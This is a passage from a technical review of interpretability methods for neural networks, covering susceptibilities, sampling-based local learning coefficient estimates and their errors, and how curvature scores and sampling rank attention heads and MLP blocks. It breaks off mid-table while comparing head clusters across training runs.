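Susceptibilities fall between the two approaches. They use small changes to the weights, as the LLC does, but compare the effects on different data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define them by mixing the training data with a small share h of other data, such as code. Let φ be the increase in the overall loss when only the component's weights move away from their trained values, and let ⟨φ⟩_h be its average over the localised distribution for the mixed data. The susceptibility is

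χ = (1/nβ)·d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, evaluated at h = 0.

It measures how the component's posterior loss responds to a slight shift in the data. Differentiating the distribution turns this into

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L),

where L′ is the loss on the other data and L the loss on the training data. So there is no need to sample again for each mixture.

Susceptibilities can distinguish the two invented heads even if both have the same weight-refined LLC. Suppose only one head's weights vary at a time, and the class losses rise in the same proportions as under ablation. For head A, the loss on code rises nine times as fast as the average, so L′ − L rises by 8φ and the susceptibility to code is −8 times the variance of φ. Head B's susceptibility to code is zero because the loss on code rises as fast as the average.

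Baker and colleagues also compute a susceptibility for each token, using that token's loss in place of L′, and subtract each head's average. A negative value then means that weight changes that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, as we would expect if the head helps predict it. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses the token.

They computed these values for the 16 heads of a small transformer with three million weights and looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern was nearly the same for every head and mostly tracked where words begin and end. The second separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven, matching the roles that Wang and colleagues had found using ablations alongside weight-refined LLCs. The same split appeared in all four training runs. But the second pattern explained only 1.8% of the variance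 in the first layer and 0.4% in the second layer, and it would have been much harder to interpret without the earlier work.

Susceptibilities can also help find input classes that nobody specified in advance. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) grouped 780,000 tokens by how the heads of Pythia-14M responded to them and found 510 interpretable clusters, including mathematical exponents and brackets after function names. Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate method that breaks activations into recurring patterns.

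Susceptibility estimates use the same sampler as the LLC, so they share its problems. Each head also needs its own sampling run, which cost Baker and colleagues about $5,000 for the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at a single checkpoint. When they compared susceptibilities with zero-ablation damage token by token, for two heads on two datasets, the correlation was negligible. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities provide new information. It also means that a strong susceptibility to code cannot replace an ablation as evidence that predictions about code depend on the head.

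## How far sampling estimates fall from known values

An LLC estimate can be wrong because the average loss over the localised distribution may not correspond to λ, even if we compute it exactly, or because the sampler may not reproduce that average. A few models have known values of λ, which let us measure both errors. These values all apply at a true minimum, so comparing estimates with them doesn't measure the further bias that arises while a network is still training.

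### What perfect sampling would give

Take a minimum where the loss is exactly quadratic. If uᵢ is the displacement along the direction with curvature hᵢ, the excess loss is ½ Σ hᵢuᵢ², and the localised distribution is

p(u) ∝ exp(−½ Σ (nβ·hᵢ + γ)·uᵢ²).

Each uᵢ is therefore an independent Gaussian with variance 1/(nβ·hᵢ + γ). The average excess loss is ½ Σ hᵢ/(nβ·hᵢ + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives

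λ̂ = ½ Σ nβ·hᵢ/(nβ·hᵢ + γ).

This formula, from Ji and colleagues, is half the damped count. Every curved direction should add 1/2, but with Wang and colleagues' settings (nβ = 30, γ = 200), a direction with curvature 1 adds only 0.07, one with curvature 6.7 adds 0.25, and one with curvature 100 adds 0.47.

A similar calculation covers degenerate directions. Suppose the excess loss along one weight w, measured from the minimum, is proportional to w^(2k), so that λ = 1/(2k). Integrating by parts shows that the average of w·(nβ·L′(w) + γw) over the localised distribution is exactly 1. Since w·L′(w) is 2k times the excess loss, this means 2k·λ̂ + γ·E[w²] = 1, or

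λ̂ = λ·(1 − γ·E[w²]).

The penalty alone would give w a variance of 1/γ, and the bracket is the fraction of that variance that the loss removes. In the one-weight w² model with the same settings, the loss removes less than 0.5% of the variance, so the estimate is 0.001 instead of 0.25.

The table gives the exact averages for three simple losses. An nβ of 72,000 is roughly the value Watanabe's theorem gives for a million examples.

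| nβ | γ | One direction of curvature 1 (λ = 0.5) | w² model at w = 0 (λ = 0.25) | x²y² at the origin (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 72,000 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 72,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Raising nβ while holding γ at 200 corrects the estimate for the quadratic loss but leaves the estimates for the two degenerate losses well below their true values. Even the loosest setting gives only 0.43 for x²y². That loss has multiplicity 2, which adds a logarithm to its volume law, so the remaining error shrinks only like 1/log(nβ).

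Setting γ close to zero creates another problem, because the sampler can drift to other solutions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies a continuous-time version of Langevin sampling that starts at a solution and has a very large inverse temperature. In the limit Larsson derives, the weights move along the set of solutions towards points with a lower λ, or with the same λ and a higher multiplicity. For the loss x²y⁴, a chain that starts on the line x = 0, where λ is 1/2, would eventually reach the line y = 0, where λ is 1/4, and stay there. We would then be measuring the complexity of a different solution from the one we trained. Larsson does not prove that the sampling process converges to this limit, and the analysis requires an analytic loss, which rules out ReLU networks.

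Localisation also interacts with the sampler's other settings. For the loss x²y², *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) reports estimates that both rise and fall as the localisation radius grows from very small values. The paper attributes this to a mixture of localisation, slope, step size and incomplete exploration.

The estimate also depends on the scale of the weights, although λ does not. In the linear network whose correct product is 1, with nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the estimate is 0.12 at x = y = 1 and 0.47 at x = 10, y = 0.1, even though the two settings are equivalent.

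Furman and Lau rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. They got stable estimates by manually setting the sampler's step sizes to match each rescaling. This preconditioning helps a chain reach its target distribution but does not change the target, so it cannot remove the dependence on scale that γ creates. We would expect their result when the penalty is weak compared with the loss.

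### What the step size adds

In the quadratic case we can also calculate the error from a finite step size η. One SGLD step with exact gradients multiplies a displacement by 1 − ηp/2, where p = nβ·h + γ, and adds noise with variance η. The variance stops changing when it reaches

1/(p·(1 − ηp/4)).

The target variance is 1/p, so the step size inflates that direction's contribution by a factor of 1/(1 − ηp/4). With Wang and colleagues' step size of 0.001, a direction with curvature 100 has p = 3,200 and a factor of 5. That direction adds 2.3 to the estimate when it should add 0.5. Above a curvature of about 127, ηp exceeds 4 and the chain swings further from the minimum with every step, until it reaches a region where the loss is no longer quadratic.

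Wang and colleagues report Hessian eigenvalues of about 5,000 for their whole network. A single head's eigenvalues may be much smaller, so we can't conclude that their estimates are this far off. But localisation lowers an estimate and a large step size raises it, so a plausible value could come from two errors that cancel.

A small enough step always keeps the chain stable for a quadratic loss, but for many degenerate losses no fixed step does. In the w² model, the loss term moves w to w·(1 − ηnβ·w²) in one step. Once ηnβ·w² exceeds 2, each step lands further from zero than the last, and the distance grows faster with every step. With η = 0.001 and nβ = 30, this happens beyond |w| = 8.2. Because Gaussian noise has no upper limit, a chain that starts at zero would eventually get there, though it would take an astronomically long time.

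Unadjusted Langevin sampling takes every proposed step without checking it against the target distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland, reviewing the general theory, explain that it diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly as the weights get larger. They prove that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the gradient grows faster than linearly when there are two or more layers. The usual proofs that SGLD converges assume slower growth. Short chains near a minimum often behave well anyway, but Hitchcock and Hoogland consider explaining this theoretically an open problem.

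### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no activation function in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network's solutions form complicated families, and mathematicians have worked out the exact λ at each solution.

In these networks, λ is half the codimension of the largest family of solutions through the point, where codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the family. For example, two 2×2 matrices whose product should be zero have eight weights. If the second matrix is zero and the first is invertible, all nearby solutions keep the second matrix at zero. This fixes four weights, so the codimension is 4 and λ = 2. If both matrices are zero, the point also lies on a five-dimensional family in which both matrices have rank at most 1. Its codimension is 3, so λ = 3/2.

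Hitchcock and Hoogland call the solutions with the lowest λ "special" and arbitrary ones "generic". Furman and Lau had earlier tested SGLD on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, but they compared each estimate with the lowest λ of any solution, which may differ from the value at the weights they sampled. Hitchcock and Hoogland know the exact value at each point because they start from matrices of zeros and ones whose λ they can calculate, then apply random changes of basis that leave λ unchanged. A formula by Miki Aoyagi gives λ for special points in networks of any size, so these networks also go up to about 100 million weights. Calculating λ for generic points requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limits those networks to about 10,000 weights.

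They compared five samplers, each run for 50,000 steps on data with a million examples:

| Sampler | Difference from SGLD | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | None | Accurate only at step sizes where many runs failed numerically |
| RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD | Divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes, with low variance |
| Adam-style SGLD | Also adapts its steps to past gradients | Similar, but gives less warning when the step is too large |
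| SGHMC | Adds momentum | Among the best two on small networks, weaker on large ones |
| SGNHT | Adds momentum and adjusts the friction | Among the best two on small networks, weaker on large ones |

Every sampler had some step size at which its average relative error was close to zero. RMSProp preconditioning did best overall because it takes smaller steps in steep directions, where a single step size for all weights would overshoot. Its advantage was clearest at one million and ten million weights and smaller at 100 million. Its failures are also easy to see, because when the step is too large, the estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest value λ can have.

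The errors depended on how degenerate the point was. SGLD's estimates were too low at special points but accurate at generic ones. The two adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at generic points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

I don't think the benchmark proves that published scores for attention heads are accurate. When comparing special and generic points, Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the step size that gave the most accurate estimates, which is impossible when the true value is unknown. They also used γ = 1 and nβ of about 72,000. At those settings, a direction gets half weight when its curvature is 0.000014. At Wang and colleagues' settings, the curvature that gets half weight is nearly half a million times higher.

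Deep linear networks also have no solutions with the kind of degeneracy seen in the w² model. In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit on λ. The w² model's single solution has codimension 1, but its λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2 because the loss is quartic.

Exact values for nonlinear networks are scarce. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions such as swish. With two inputs, one hidden unit, one output and a correct output of zero, the bound is 1/2, compared with 3/2 for a regular model with three weights. An accurate estimate must lie between half the Hessian's rank and the upper bound. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) also studies the lower limit. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026)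 provides further exact values and suggests testing SGLD against them as future work.

### Two weights, up to five layers

The worst errors against known values come from networks with only two weights. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues built networks that use the same 2×2 matrix in every layer. Its entries are simple polynomials in the two weights, the activation function squares its input, and the correct output is zero. Their algorithm computes the exact λ at the point where both weights are zero. They then ran SGLD at that point with γ = 1, a step size of 0.00001 and five chains of 10,000 draws.

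| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% too low |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% too low |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% too low |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% too low |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% too low |

They repeated the test with activation functions that raise their input to the third or fourth power. Every estimate was again too low, and sampling produced no estimate for the three largest networks.

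The chains were probably too short for the deeper networks. With five layers, the output grows at least as fast as the 31st power of the distance from zero, so the loss barely rises until the weights have moved most of the way to 1. But the noise typically moves a weight by only about 0.3 in 10,000 steps of this size. A larger step or a longer chain might give much better estimates, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that they used one fixed setting for every network. The results still show how poor the estimates from a fixed setting can become as degeneracy increases, even with two weights and a minimum whose location we know exactly.

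### Failures on trained transformers

No one knows the exact λ of a trained transformer, but we can check whether the estimates converge and agree with each other. Shirodkar did this on small transformers that had learned modular addition. For one model, a search over a 5×5 grid of settings led to an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for all the weights together. Settings fixed in advance did not carry over to a model with a different activation function, where they gave 157 ± 57. The failure shows in the large uncertainty and in a standard measure of disagreement between chains, which was 1.30 when it should be close to 1. The gap between 116.7 and 157 is not itself an error, because the two models may have different values of λ.

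Shirodkar then tried 18 checkpoints from models trained with different optimisers, tuning the step size and γ separately for each. He accepted an estimate only if it was positive and the disagreement measure was at most 1.1. Seven of the 18 failed, and four of those came from networks that one optimiser, Muon, had trained without weight decay and that had not yet started to simplify. Leaving out the failures could therefore distort a comparison between stages of training. Tuning γ separately is also risky because, by the quadratic formula, the curvature at which a direction gets half weight changes tenfold when γ does, and Shirodkar's search allowed values of both 10 and 100.

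Smaller components are harder to measure. One MLP block in the first model scored 147 ± 2, higher than the 116.7 for the whole model. This would be impossible with a quadratic loss and the same settings for both, because freezing weights can only lower the damped count. Either the settings differed or at least one estimate was off by far more than its error bar, which only measures how much the chains disagree.

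For a single dead hidden unit, whose incoming and outgoing weights had shrunk nearly to zero, the estimate was negative and no setting fixed it. The error was probably larger than the quantity Shirodkar wanted to measure. The theoretical coefficient along the line that switches this unit back on is 1/6, and an error of ±2, as in the block estimate, would be 12 times as large.

The problem depends on how large a component's λ is compared with the error, not only on the component's size. The sampler can detect a whole block that has stopped working. In another network, one MLP block no longer responded to its input, and its median score was 0.4, compared with 17 to 756 for the same block when trained with other optimisers.

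Attention heads fall between blocks and single units in size. Hitchcock and Hoogland tracked individual heads through the training of a four-layer transformer. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning gave consistent estimates across runs. Plain SGLD did not, and it could return plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning. So the smallest component with usable estimates seems to be about the size of a head, at least with a preconditioned sampler, although consistent estimates can still share a bias.

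### Does the order survive?

Defenders of the LLC reply that comparisons still come out right if every estimate is too low by a similar proportion.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested this on their linear networks by counting how many pairs of estimates were in the correct order. The adaptive samplers did well over a wide range of step sizes, including some too small to give accurate values. This is good evidence for the defence, but most of the pairs were probably easy to order. In the class with about ten million weights, layer widths range from 500 to 2,000, and λ lies between about a quarter and a half of the squared width. It is therefore at most 125,000 at the smallest width and at least 1,000,000 at the largest, and even a very poor estimator could tell those two apart. Two attention heads of the same shape are likely to have much closer values of λ.

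The two-weight networks provide a harder test. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues report both an exact value and an estimate for ten networks. The estimates are off by up to 75%, but they still put 42 of the 45 pairs in the right order. The three pairs in the wrong order are among the seven whose exact values differ by less than a factor of 1.5. In one of the three, the exact values are 0.188 and 0.150, but the estimates are 0.081 and 0.093. In all three, the networks have different activation functions.

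Even a perfect sampler can rank components in the wrong order. Suppose one component has three directions of curvature 100 and another has ten directions of curvature 1. Their true coefficients are 1.5 and 5. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the quadratic formula gives 1.4 and 0.7, so the simpler component looks about twice as complex as the other. More chains or draws would only make us more confident in the wrong order. The order becomes correct once γ falls below about 72, so repeating the estimates at γ = 50 would reveal the reversal.

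## Whether curvature and sampling rank components alike

If the loss is exactly quadratic, a perfect sampler returns half the damped count, so curvature and sampling must rank components identically when they use the same damping. Whether they agree in practice has to be checked, because real losses have higher-order terms, samplers are inexact, and most curvature scores people compute are not the damped count.

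The quadratic formula suggests that the estimate is close to nβ/(2γ) times the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) when every curvature is far below γ/(nβ), and close to half the Hessian's rank when every nonzero curvature is far above it. Most estimates fall between these cases, where neither the trace nor the rank has to order components as the estimate does. For example, with nβ = 30 and γ = 200, one direction of curvature 100 adds 0.47 to the estimate and twenty directions of curvature 1 add 1.30 in total, although the single direction has five times their combined trace.

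### Hessian traces in a two-layer transformer

Wang and colleagues compared their LLC curves with three curvature measures on the same two-layer transformer. They estimated the trace of the Hessian H with Hutchinson's method, which averages vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1. The product of two different entries of v averages to zero and the square of each entry is 1, so the average approximates the sum of H's diagonal entries, which is the trace. Automatic differentiation computes Hv without building H. For a single attention head, they treated the loss as a function of that head's weights alone.

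| Measure | Computed for | Data samples | Random probes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | Whole model and each head | 100 | 50 | Partly separated the head types, but unstable |
| Fisher trace | Whole model only | 30 | 5 | Similar curve with more noise |
| Approximate Hessian rank | Whole model only | 3 | 1 | Inconclusive |

The Hessian trace did best. In the first layer, it partly separated the types of head that the LLC curves had separated. The grouping was less clear in the second layer, where one of the two induction heads resembled a multigram head. For the whole model, the trace showed two of the boundaries between known stages of training but missed another. It also kept rising late in training, after the LLC had mostly levelled off. The curves for individual heads were so noisy that Wang and colleagues could not always tell a real peak from noise. The curves were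 even noisier on computer code, and some earlier runs with less compute had been less noisy, which suggests a problem with the method.

For the Fisher trace, the paper replaces the training text with model-generated strings. It attributes the extra noise to drawing new strings at every checkpoint, but it also uses less than a third as many samples and a tenth as many probes as for the Hessian trace. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the Fisher trace is inherently noisier.

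The rank estimate counted eigenvalues above a threshold, using a polynomial that approximates a step function. Wang and colleagues tried a fixed threshold of 500 and an adaptive one of 7% of the largest eigenvalue. The two thresholds gave different curves, and neither curve showed the stage boundaries clearly. The fixed threshold is 75 times the curvature to which the LLC estimate gives half weight at their sampler settings. With that threshold, the count left out directions of curvature 100, to which the LLC estimate would give 94% of full weight, so disagreement between the rank and LLC estimates is to be expected.

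In their comparison with ablations, they remark briefly that the order of the heads by resampling-ablation score at the end of training was "very close" to the order by LLC, and that both were similar to the order by Hessian trace. This is their most relevant finding on ranking, but they give no correlation, so it is a judgement from plotted curves. With only 16 heads in the model, even a correlation of 0.8 would have a standard 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.93.

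Wang and colleagues argue that agreement between the trace and the LLC is meaningful because the two methods are unlikely to share errors. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the LLC sampler uses gradients at many nearby points. This is a good argument about numerical errors, but both scores depend on the arbitrary scale of a head's weights, so they could produce the same misleading ranking.

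They also treat the differences between the curves as tentative evidence that the LLC contains information beyond the Hessian. But the curves could differ simply because, even when the loss is exactly quadratic, a direction's contribution to the trace grows without limit as its curvature rises, while its contribution to the LLC estimate levels off at ½. Comparing the LLC with a damped count at damping 6.7 would remove this mismatch.

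### One block, seven optimisers

Shirodkar did compare sampling with a damped count. He trained one-layer transformers, with four attention heads and a width of 128, to add two numbers modulo 113. He used seven optimisers, with three random seeds for each, and scored the models once they had learned the task, at 98% to 100% validation accuracy. Two of the optimisers are "gauge-fixed", meaning they are modified to account for symmetries in the weights.

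For each network, he sampled a weight-refined LLC for the MLP block and another for the attention block. He then computed half the damped count from each block's K-FAC factors, with damping 0.1. The table gives the median over seeds for networks with squared-ReLU activations.

| Optimiser | MLP: sampled LLC | MLP: half the damped count | Attention: sampled LLC | Attention: half the damped count |
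|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 756 | 65 | 624 | 191 |
| Muon | 17 | 9 | 175 | 22 |
| Muon with weight decay | 27 | 6 | 146 | 14 |
| AdamW | 23 | 20 | 352 | 140 |
| AdamW, matched settings | 55 | 12 | 634 | 198 |
| Gauge-fixed Muon | 66 | 49 | 207 | 122 |
| Gauge-fixed Adam | 0.4 | 0.0 | 230 | 258 |

The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.82 for the MLP block and 0.79 for the attention block. Using rank, which counts directions without weighting them, gave a correlation of only 0.29.

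Shirodkar explains the low figure by pointing to the SGD network. Its MLP block has a low rank because its inputs vary in few directions, yet it has the highest sampled LLC of all. Hessian rank and the damped count can put components in opposite orders. Suppose one block has ten directions of curvature 0.001 and another has three of curvature 10. The ranks are 10 and 3, but at damping 0.1 the damped counts are 0.1 and 3.0. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* defends the Hessian rank as an intuitively reasonable measure of effective dimension, partly because it is an upper bound on the damped count, but that bound can be very loose, as it is for the first block in this example.

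Seven points are very few for a rank correlation. With the usual Fisher transformation, the 95% intervals are:

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, damped count | 0.82 | 0.18 to 0.97 |
| Attention, damped count | 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.97 |
| Bare rank | 0.29 | −0.60 to 0.85 |

These intervals are rough at this sample size, but an exact calculation gives only slightly stronger evidence of agreement. If the scores were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.82 would occur in about 1.7% of random orderings, and one of at least 0.79 in about 2.4%. The scores probably do agree to some extent, but the agreement could be weak. It makes sense in theory that weighting would do better than a bare rank, but these seven points are poor evidence for it.

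One network also strongly affects both correlations. In the network trained with gauge-fixed Adam, the scaling factor before the MLP block had collapsed to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the block received a constant input. Both methods correctly give the block a score of almost zero, but this is an easy case. Without this network, the MLP correlation falls to 0.71, and about 7% of random orderings would do at least as well. The attention correlation rises to 1.00, because this network caused all the disagreement there.

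The values agree much less well than the order. If the loss were quadratic, K-FAC exact and the damping matched, each block's two scores would be equal. Instead, the sampled LLC is between 0.9 and 12 times the curvature score. We cannot tell from the table how much of the discrepancy comes from K-FAC's approximation, mismatched damping, the sampler or higher-order terms.

A more basic limitation is that the correlations compare the same block across differently trained networks, whereas finding specialised heads requires ranking components within one network. Within a network, the table shows only whether the MLP or the attention block scores higher. The two methods agree on this in six of the seven networks, with SGD the exception. But the damped count is higher for attention in all seven, so a rule that always picked attention would agree with the other method just as often.

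Estimators that agree across networks may also disagree within a training run. Shirodkar compared two scores on eleven checkpoints of other small transformers: the sampled LLC of the whole model, and an estimate that takes even less compute, based on counting dead units in the MLP blocks. The rank correlation was 0.66, mainly because both scores separated two families of optimisers. Within a single run, the two scores moved in opposite directions.

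All seven kinds of network solved the task, yet the highest MLP score is 44 times the lowest, even excluding the dead block. A score therefore describes the solution that one optimiser happened to reach, including any unnecessary structure that weight decay would have removed. A high score doesn't mean that the task needs a complex MLP block.

### Many components of one model

Ji and colleagues came closer to a comparison within one model. They measured all 144 attention heads and MLP blocks of Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task at 154 training checkpoints. Their loss was the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes the trained weights an exact minimum. They measured each weight's movement relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix, so a radius of 0.1 means that the sampler would move weights by about a tenth of that size if the loss had no effect.

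For seven of the components at six checkpoints, they ran a sampler on the real loss and again on its quadratic approximation. The sampler rejects some proposed steps, which corrects the error from a finite step size.

| Radius | Difference between the real loss and its quadratic approximation |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | At most 1.2% |
| 0.15 | 1% to 10% |
| 0.4 | Up to 30% to 60% for MLP blocks |

At the largest radius, the chains for MLP blocks had moved far enough to change the model's predictions beyond the limits Ji and colleagues had set. So exact curvature gives nearly the same answer as sampling wherever the sampled models still behave roughly like the original.

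Higher-order terms would rarely change the order of these seven components. At the final checkpoint, half the Fisher trace ranges from 0.037 to 0.506 across the components. With a radius of 0.15 and an inverse temperature of 1,000, higher-order terms add between 0.6% and 4.1%. That could swap two heads that both score 0.050, but no other two components are that close.

This is the strongest evidence that curvature and sampling agree, but much of the agreement comes from the settings. Where the chains passed their checks, the loss had hardly changed the distribution of the weights, so the sampled estimate was little more than the Fisher trace multiplied by a constant. The estimate should behave more like a count of directions at inverse temperatures of 100,000 and above, but many of the chains failed their checks there. Such a count may also have no natural cutoff, since Ji and colleagues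 found no gap in the Fisher spectrum and their count kept growing as they raised the inverse temperature.

The agreement largely disappeared with a standard SGLD sampler, whose chains moved each weight by several times its typical size. Ji and colleagues followed every component through training and correlated its curvature with its SGLD estimate, after removing the effects of the loss, weight scale and training step. The median correlation was −0.07 for the Fisher trace. A measure of how the loss departs from a quadratic had a correlation of 0.50, after also controlling for the Fisher trace. These correlations compare each component with itself over time, so they don't show how the methods would rank components at one checkpoint. But they suggest that a sampler that moves far from the trained weights measures something that curvature doesn't. It is doubtful that this is a property of the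 trained model, since the sampled models no longer make the same predictions.

Ji and colleagues also report that their sampled LLC ranked the final model's 144 components similarly to zero ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets. Component size may explain part of the higher correlation. An MLP block in Pythia-1B has 16 times as many weights as a head, and among the 33 components whose Fisher traces the paper lists, every MLP block scores above every head. If removing MLP blocks also does more damage, a score could reach a fairly high correlation without ranking the heads correctly.

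### What each method costs

The case for curvature rests partly on its low cost, but "curvature" covers calculations of very different sizes.

| Method | Work for one score |
|---|---|
| K-FAC damped count (Shirodkar) | One forward and backward pass |
| Hessian trace (Wang and colleagues) | 50 Hessian-vector products on 100 samples |
| Fisher spectrum without K-FAC (Ji and colleagues) | 128 Hessian-vector products on 128 strings |
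| SGLD for one head (Wang and colleagues) | 800 updates |
| SGLD for one component (Ji and colleagues) | 320 updates on 8 strings each |

K-FAC needs by far the least compute. One pass over the data can collect the factors for every layer, whereas sampling needs separate chains for each component. The rest of the compute goes to finding the factors' eigenvalues, and it grows with the cube of the layer's width.

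The Hessian trace has a smaller advantage over the LLC. Its settings are easier to choose, but Wang and colleagues describe the two as needing similar amounts of compute. Estimating the fuller spectrum can take more compute than sampling. Ji and colleagues' calculation processes 16,384 strings per component, compared with 2,560 for their SGLD runs, and a Hessian-vector product takes more compute than a gradient. But their SGLD runs were too short to settle. In 90.5% of the runs they checked for individual components, the average loss was still higher in the second half of the retained draws than in the first.

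Finding good sampler settings often takes more compute than the final estimate. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) needed 4,400 forward and backward passes for a calibrated LLC estimate of one small network, and cite recommendations of 10,000 to 1,000,000. Their least compute-intensive alternative uses one forward pass to find the smallest singular value of a layer's activations. This value tracks how close the layer is to having a dead direction, but doesn't provide a complexity score for a head.

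Shirodkar reports that searching over 25 sampler settings and computing the estimate took 453 seconds, while his own method took 18 seconds. The sampler estimated the LLC of a whole model, whereas his method calculated the order of a single degenerate direction, so the 25-fold difference in time is not a fair measure of the saving.

### A test within one model

A decisive test would rank many components of the same shape in one network. The 128 attention heads of Pythia-1B would be suitable, since each has about 2.1 million weights and size could not produce the agreement. If the correlation were 0.8, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.73 to 0.85, though this treats the heads as independent, which heads in one network are not. The test could run as follows:

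1. Score every head with the K-FAC damped count, the damped count from the Fisher matrix without K-FAC, and the sampled LLC. Use the same text, loss and units for the weights throughout, and set the damping to γ/(nβ).
2. Repeat the sampling with new random seeds and new text. If the sampler does not reproduce its own ranking, a low correlation with curvature means little.
3. Vary γ and nβ, while checking that the sampled weights preserve the model's predictions. Some settings should let the higher-order terms matter, because otherwise the quadratic formula almost guarantees agreement.
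4. Quantise the heads that the methods rank differently, one at a time, and see which score better predicts the precision each head needs.

When Ji and colleagues averaged only the retained draws instead of all updates, the typical estimate nearly doubled, but the two rankings of the 144 components had a median correlation of 0.994. This is some evidence that the sampler is consistent, although both averages came from the same chains, so it does not show that new chains would give the same ranking.

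Ranking the heads alone will be harder than ranking heads and MLP blocks together. For the 21 heads with published values at the final checkpoint, half the Fisher trace ranges only from 0.035 to 0.081, and 13 of the values lie between 0.045 and 0.058. A 10% error could reorder many of these heads.

This test matters most for the K-FAC score. The close agreement in Pythia-1B was between sampling and exact curvature, and K-FAC adds its independence assumption, which is least accurate for specialised components. If the exact damped count matched the sampler and K-FAC did not, the K-FAC score would be unreliable for the heads that interpretability researchers most want to find. If K-FAC also matched, there would be little reason to spend the extra compute on sampling just to rank heads at those settings.

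## What component scores revealed about attention heads

Even if curvature and sampling ranked attention heads identically, we would still need to know what a score implies about a head's job. The most detailed evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who introduced the refined LLCs. They trained a two-layer transformer, with attention heads but no MLP blocks, for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. The model has about three million weights and eight heads per layer, few enough heads to examine each by hand. In their notation, 1:6 is head 6 in layer 1, counting both from 0.

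### Labelling sixteen heads

To find out what each head does, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated it and collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions suffered most, out of 100,000 text samples. A program then tested each of these tokens against four patterns in order:

1. Induction: the token continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text.
2. Bracket matching: the token closes something that an earlier token opened. This includes quotation marks and pairs such as "neither" and "nor".
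3. Skip n-gram: the token completes a common sequence with a gap, such as "prevent ... from", taken from a prepared list.
4. N-gram: the token completes a contiguous sequence that occurs at least twice among the collected tokens.

They first identified the induction heads and the heads that consistently attend to the previous or current token, relying partly on attention patterns. They labelled each remaining head by the pattern that explained more of its tokens than any other, even if that was well under half. They also read through examples by hand.

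| Type | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | |
| Current-token | 0:5 | |
| Induction | | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram, mainly brackets | 0:7 | 1:3, 1:5 |
| Other multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 |

Some labels are much better supported than others. Bracket matching explained 98% of the tokens for head 1:5, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7.

The labels also describe the tokens where ablating a head raises the loss most, and those tokens may not account for most of the head's total effect. At 1,024 tokens per sample, 100,000 samples contain about 100 million tokens. If ablating a head raises the loss by 0.01 nats per token on average, the total increase is about a million nats. A thousand tokens with increases of 10 nats each would account for 1% of that. A head could therefore be labelled a bracket head on the basis of a small share of its total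 effect.

### Curves that match the labels

Wang and colleagues estimated each head's weight-refined LLC at many checkpoints, which gave one curve per head. They then grouped the curves with K-means, which divides items into a chosen number of clusters so that each item is close to its cluster's average.

With two clusters in layer 1, the algorithm put the two induction heads in one and the six multigram heads in the other. With three clusters in layer 0, it gave the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the five multigram heads a cluster each. These matches are unlikely to be luck. Two heads drawn at random from eight would be the induction pair one time in 28, and a random division of layer 0 into groups of five, two and one would match the labels one time in 168.

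Those odds are too generous because the researchers made several choices during the analysis. They picked the number of clusters by looking at the results. They also joined each head's curve on the Pile to its curve on computer code from GitHub, so the clustering used more than the ordinary weight-refined LLC. They tried four clustering algorithms, which did not all group the layer 0 heads the same way. Two of the four kept the previous-token and current-token heads together and split the multigram heads instead. That division scored better than the one that matched the labels on two of three standard measures of cluster quality, although Wang and colleagues doubt that such measures work with only eight curves.

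The finer divisions are weaker evidence. When layer 1 was divided into four clusters, three of the four algorithms paired the bracket heads, 1:3 and 1:5. But once the induction heads form one pair, randomly pairing the other six heads would put the bracket heads together one time in five.

The better test is whether the clusters transfer to new networks. Wang and colleagues trained three more models from different random seeds and assigned the new models' heads to the clusters found in the original model, using a version of K-means that compares the shapes of curves.

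| New run | Layer 1, two clusters | Layer 0, two clusters | Layer 0, three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
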